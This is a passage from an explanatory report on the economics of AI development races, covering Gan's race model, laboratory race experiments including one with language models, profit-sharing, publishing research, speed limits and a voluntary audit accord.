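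The difference in risk between racing and a common rule has two causes. Each company wants to beat the others to the prize, and each counts only a third of the danger it creates because its rivals bear the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates 91% of the difference. If companies already count all the danger they create, removing the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%.

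If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Competition for the prize is then the smaller of the two causes.

These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of κ that produces this result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain why companies go this fast, given Gan's other assumptions. It can't show that competition causes them to do so, because Gan assumed that speed when he set up the model.

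The common rule is also extreme, allowing companies to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. The limit is this strict partly because the model leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and assumes that the danger ends once the period is over. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

The model is more useful for comparing prizes. If the winner got twice as much as each loser instead of four times as much, W would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. With the same decisiveness, the race would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Halving the decisiveness has the same effect, because the results depend only on the product of κ and π.

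Like Armstrong and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each new company adds its own computing power to the total. Gan compares this with a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which an industry has a fixed amount of resources and dividing them among more companies shifts them towards speed.

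Gan also describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two companies choose how quickly to advance. They can go on racing forever only if the risk of a disaster is low. Hiding their capabilities makes it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because neither can be sure that the other is going slowly too. This is another reason to doubt that secrecy is generally safer.

What developers believe about the prize may matter more than its true size. Companies have shared the market for AI models so far, which suggests a modest commercial prize, but a company that expects a lead to become permanent will still behave as if W were close to 1. The structural biologists described earlier thought that losing a race would reduce their citations by almost three times as much as it did, and they had far more past races to learn from than AI developers have.

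### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Online participants played in pairs as technology companies, and 340 people completed the game. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a slightly higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

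The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% version would make people more careful than the 60% version, but it didn't. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also didn't predict how they played.

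Later analysis found that players responded to each other, with the odds of choosing Unsafe about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Being behind made Unsafe choices more likely when both players had just chosen Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The game was extremely decisive, since a lead of half a step won the whole prize. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win and carried at most a 10% risk of a setback. This may explain why people took so many risks. But the experiment never varied the prize or the decisiveness, so it can't show how either affects safety. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas disasters in the models are shared.

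In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most often (83%). Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, and people 56%. Each model tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people's choices varied much more.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words. The results show that a company shouldn't assume two AI advisers would recommend the same level of risk, but they provide little evidence of what either would do in a real race.

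### Sharing the winnings

All these models suggest that a race would be safer if the losers fared better. Rivals could own shares in each other, as Google does in Anthropic. They could also commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above an extremely high level, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020).

A promise to share profits has to be enforceable after somebody has won. If the winner became powerful enough to ignore courts and governments, its rivals could not collect, and they would know this beforehand. Money is also poor compensation for a country that fears military domination. Profit-sharing should therefore work better between companies in one country than between hostile states.

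OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would remove the reason to race when a project is close to succeeding, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

### Publishing research

In Gan's model, companies would slow to the same pace as under a common rule if they all published every discovery about AI capabilities immediately. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a company win. Each discovery would also move every company forward, so a company that added to the danger would itself face all the added danger.

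This would work only if companies published everything immediately. A company that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept its best ideas private could still win the race. Foreign rivals could also read anything published, a possibility Gan's model leaves out, and so could people who wanted to misuse the technology.

Companies could instead reveal how capable their systems are without explaining how they built them, which is the kind of openness Emery-Xu and colleagues studied. This helps imitators less, but it leaves the prize in place and could make a close, highly decisive race more dangerous.

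### Limits on speed

A company has little reason to slow down alone. In Gan's example, if one of three companies almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among others, for the objection that a company that slows down may lose its commercial lead.

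Developers' behaviour has been consistent with this. In March 2023, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading developers carried on. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to slowing down.

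A limit that covered every company would remove much of the fear of falling behind, but each company would still gain by secretly breaking it. Someone would have to check how much computing power each company used for research, and foreign developers would need to accept similar checks. Otherwise, the race between companies would become a race between countries. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the United States would give China an enormous advantage by stopping alone, and points to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

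### Audits without speed limits

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

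Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by finishing earlier. But the accord could make the race safer if companies put more effort into safety. If it led all three companies in the model to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the companies would respond to the lower danger by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%.

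Gan may be too pessimistic about audits. His model assumes that an audit never stops a company's research. If a bad report led a board to delay a training run, or customers to refuse a product, cutting corners would save less time, and part of the effect of audits would be to slow careless companies. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, which makes it harder for customers to respond to them.

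### What competition is good for

Slowing down also has drawbacks. Competition has helped to make AI models much cheaper, and people would have to wait longer for new medicines and other discoveries. Gan assumes that the benefits lose 3% of their value for each year of delay, so extending the race from 18 months to 69 months reduces their value by about 12%. That is a small loss if the delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. But in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median answers range from 5% to 10%. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is that low should reject such a long delay, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

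Competition also prevents one company from controlling the technology. In Gan's model, a single company would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear the whole risk to the industry's profits. But it could charge customers whatever they were willing to pay, and a government would find it harder to replace if it behaved badly. A merger could therefore make the race safer but create the concentrated power that makes winning so valuable.

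A common limit on research would leave several companies competing on price and service. Gan argues that competition authorities could treat such a limit differently from an agreement on prices or output. But both require rivals to meet and agree on how to behave. The accord's signatories have already promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that this may raise competition concerns.
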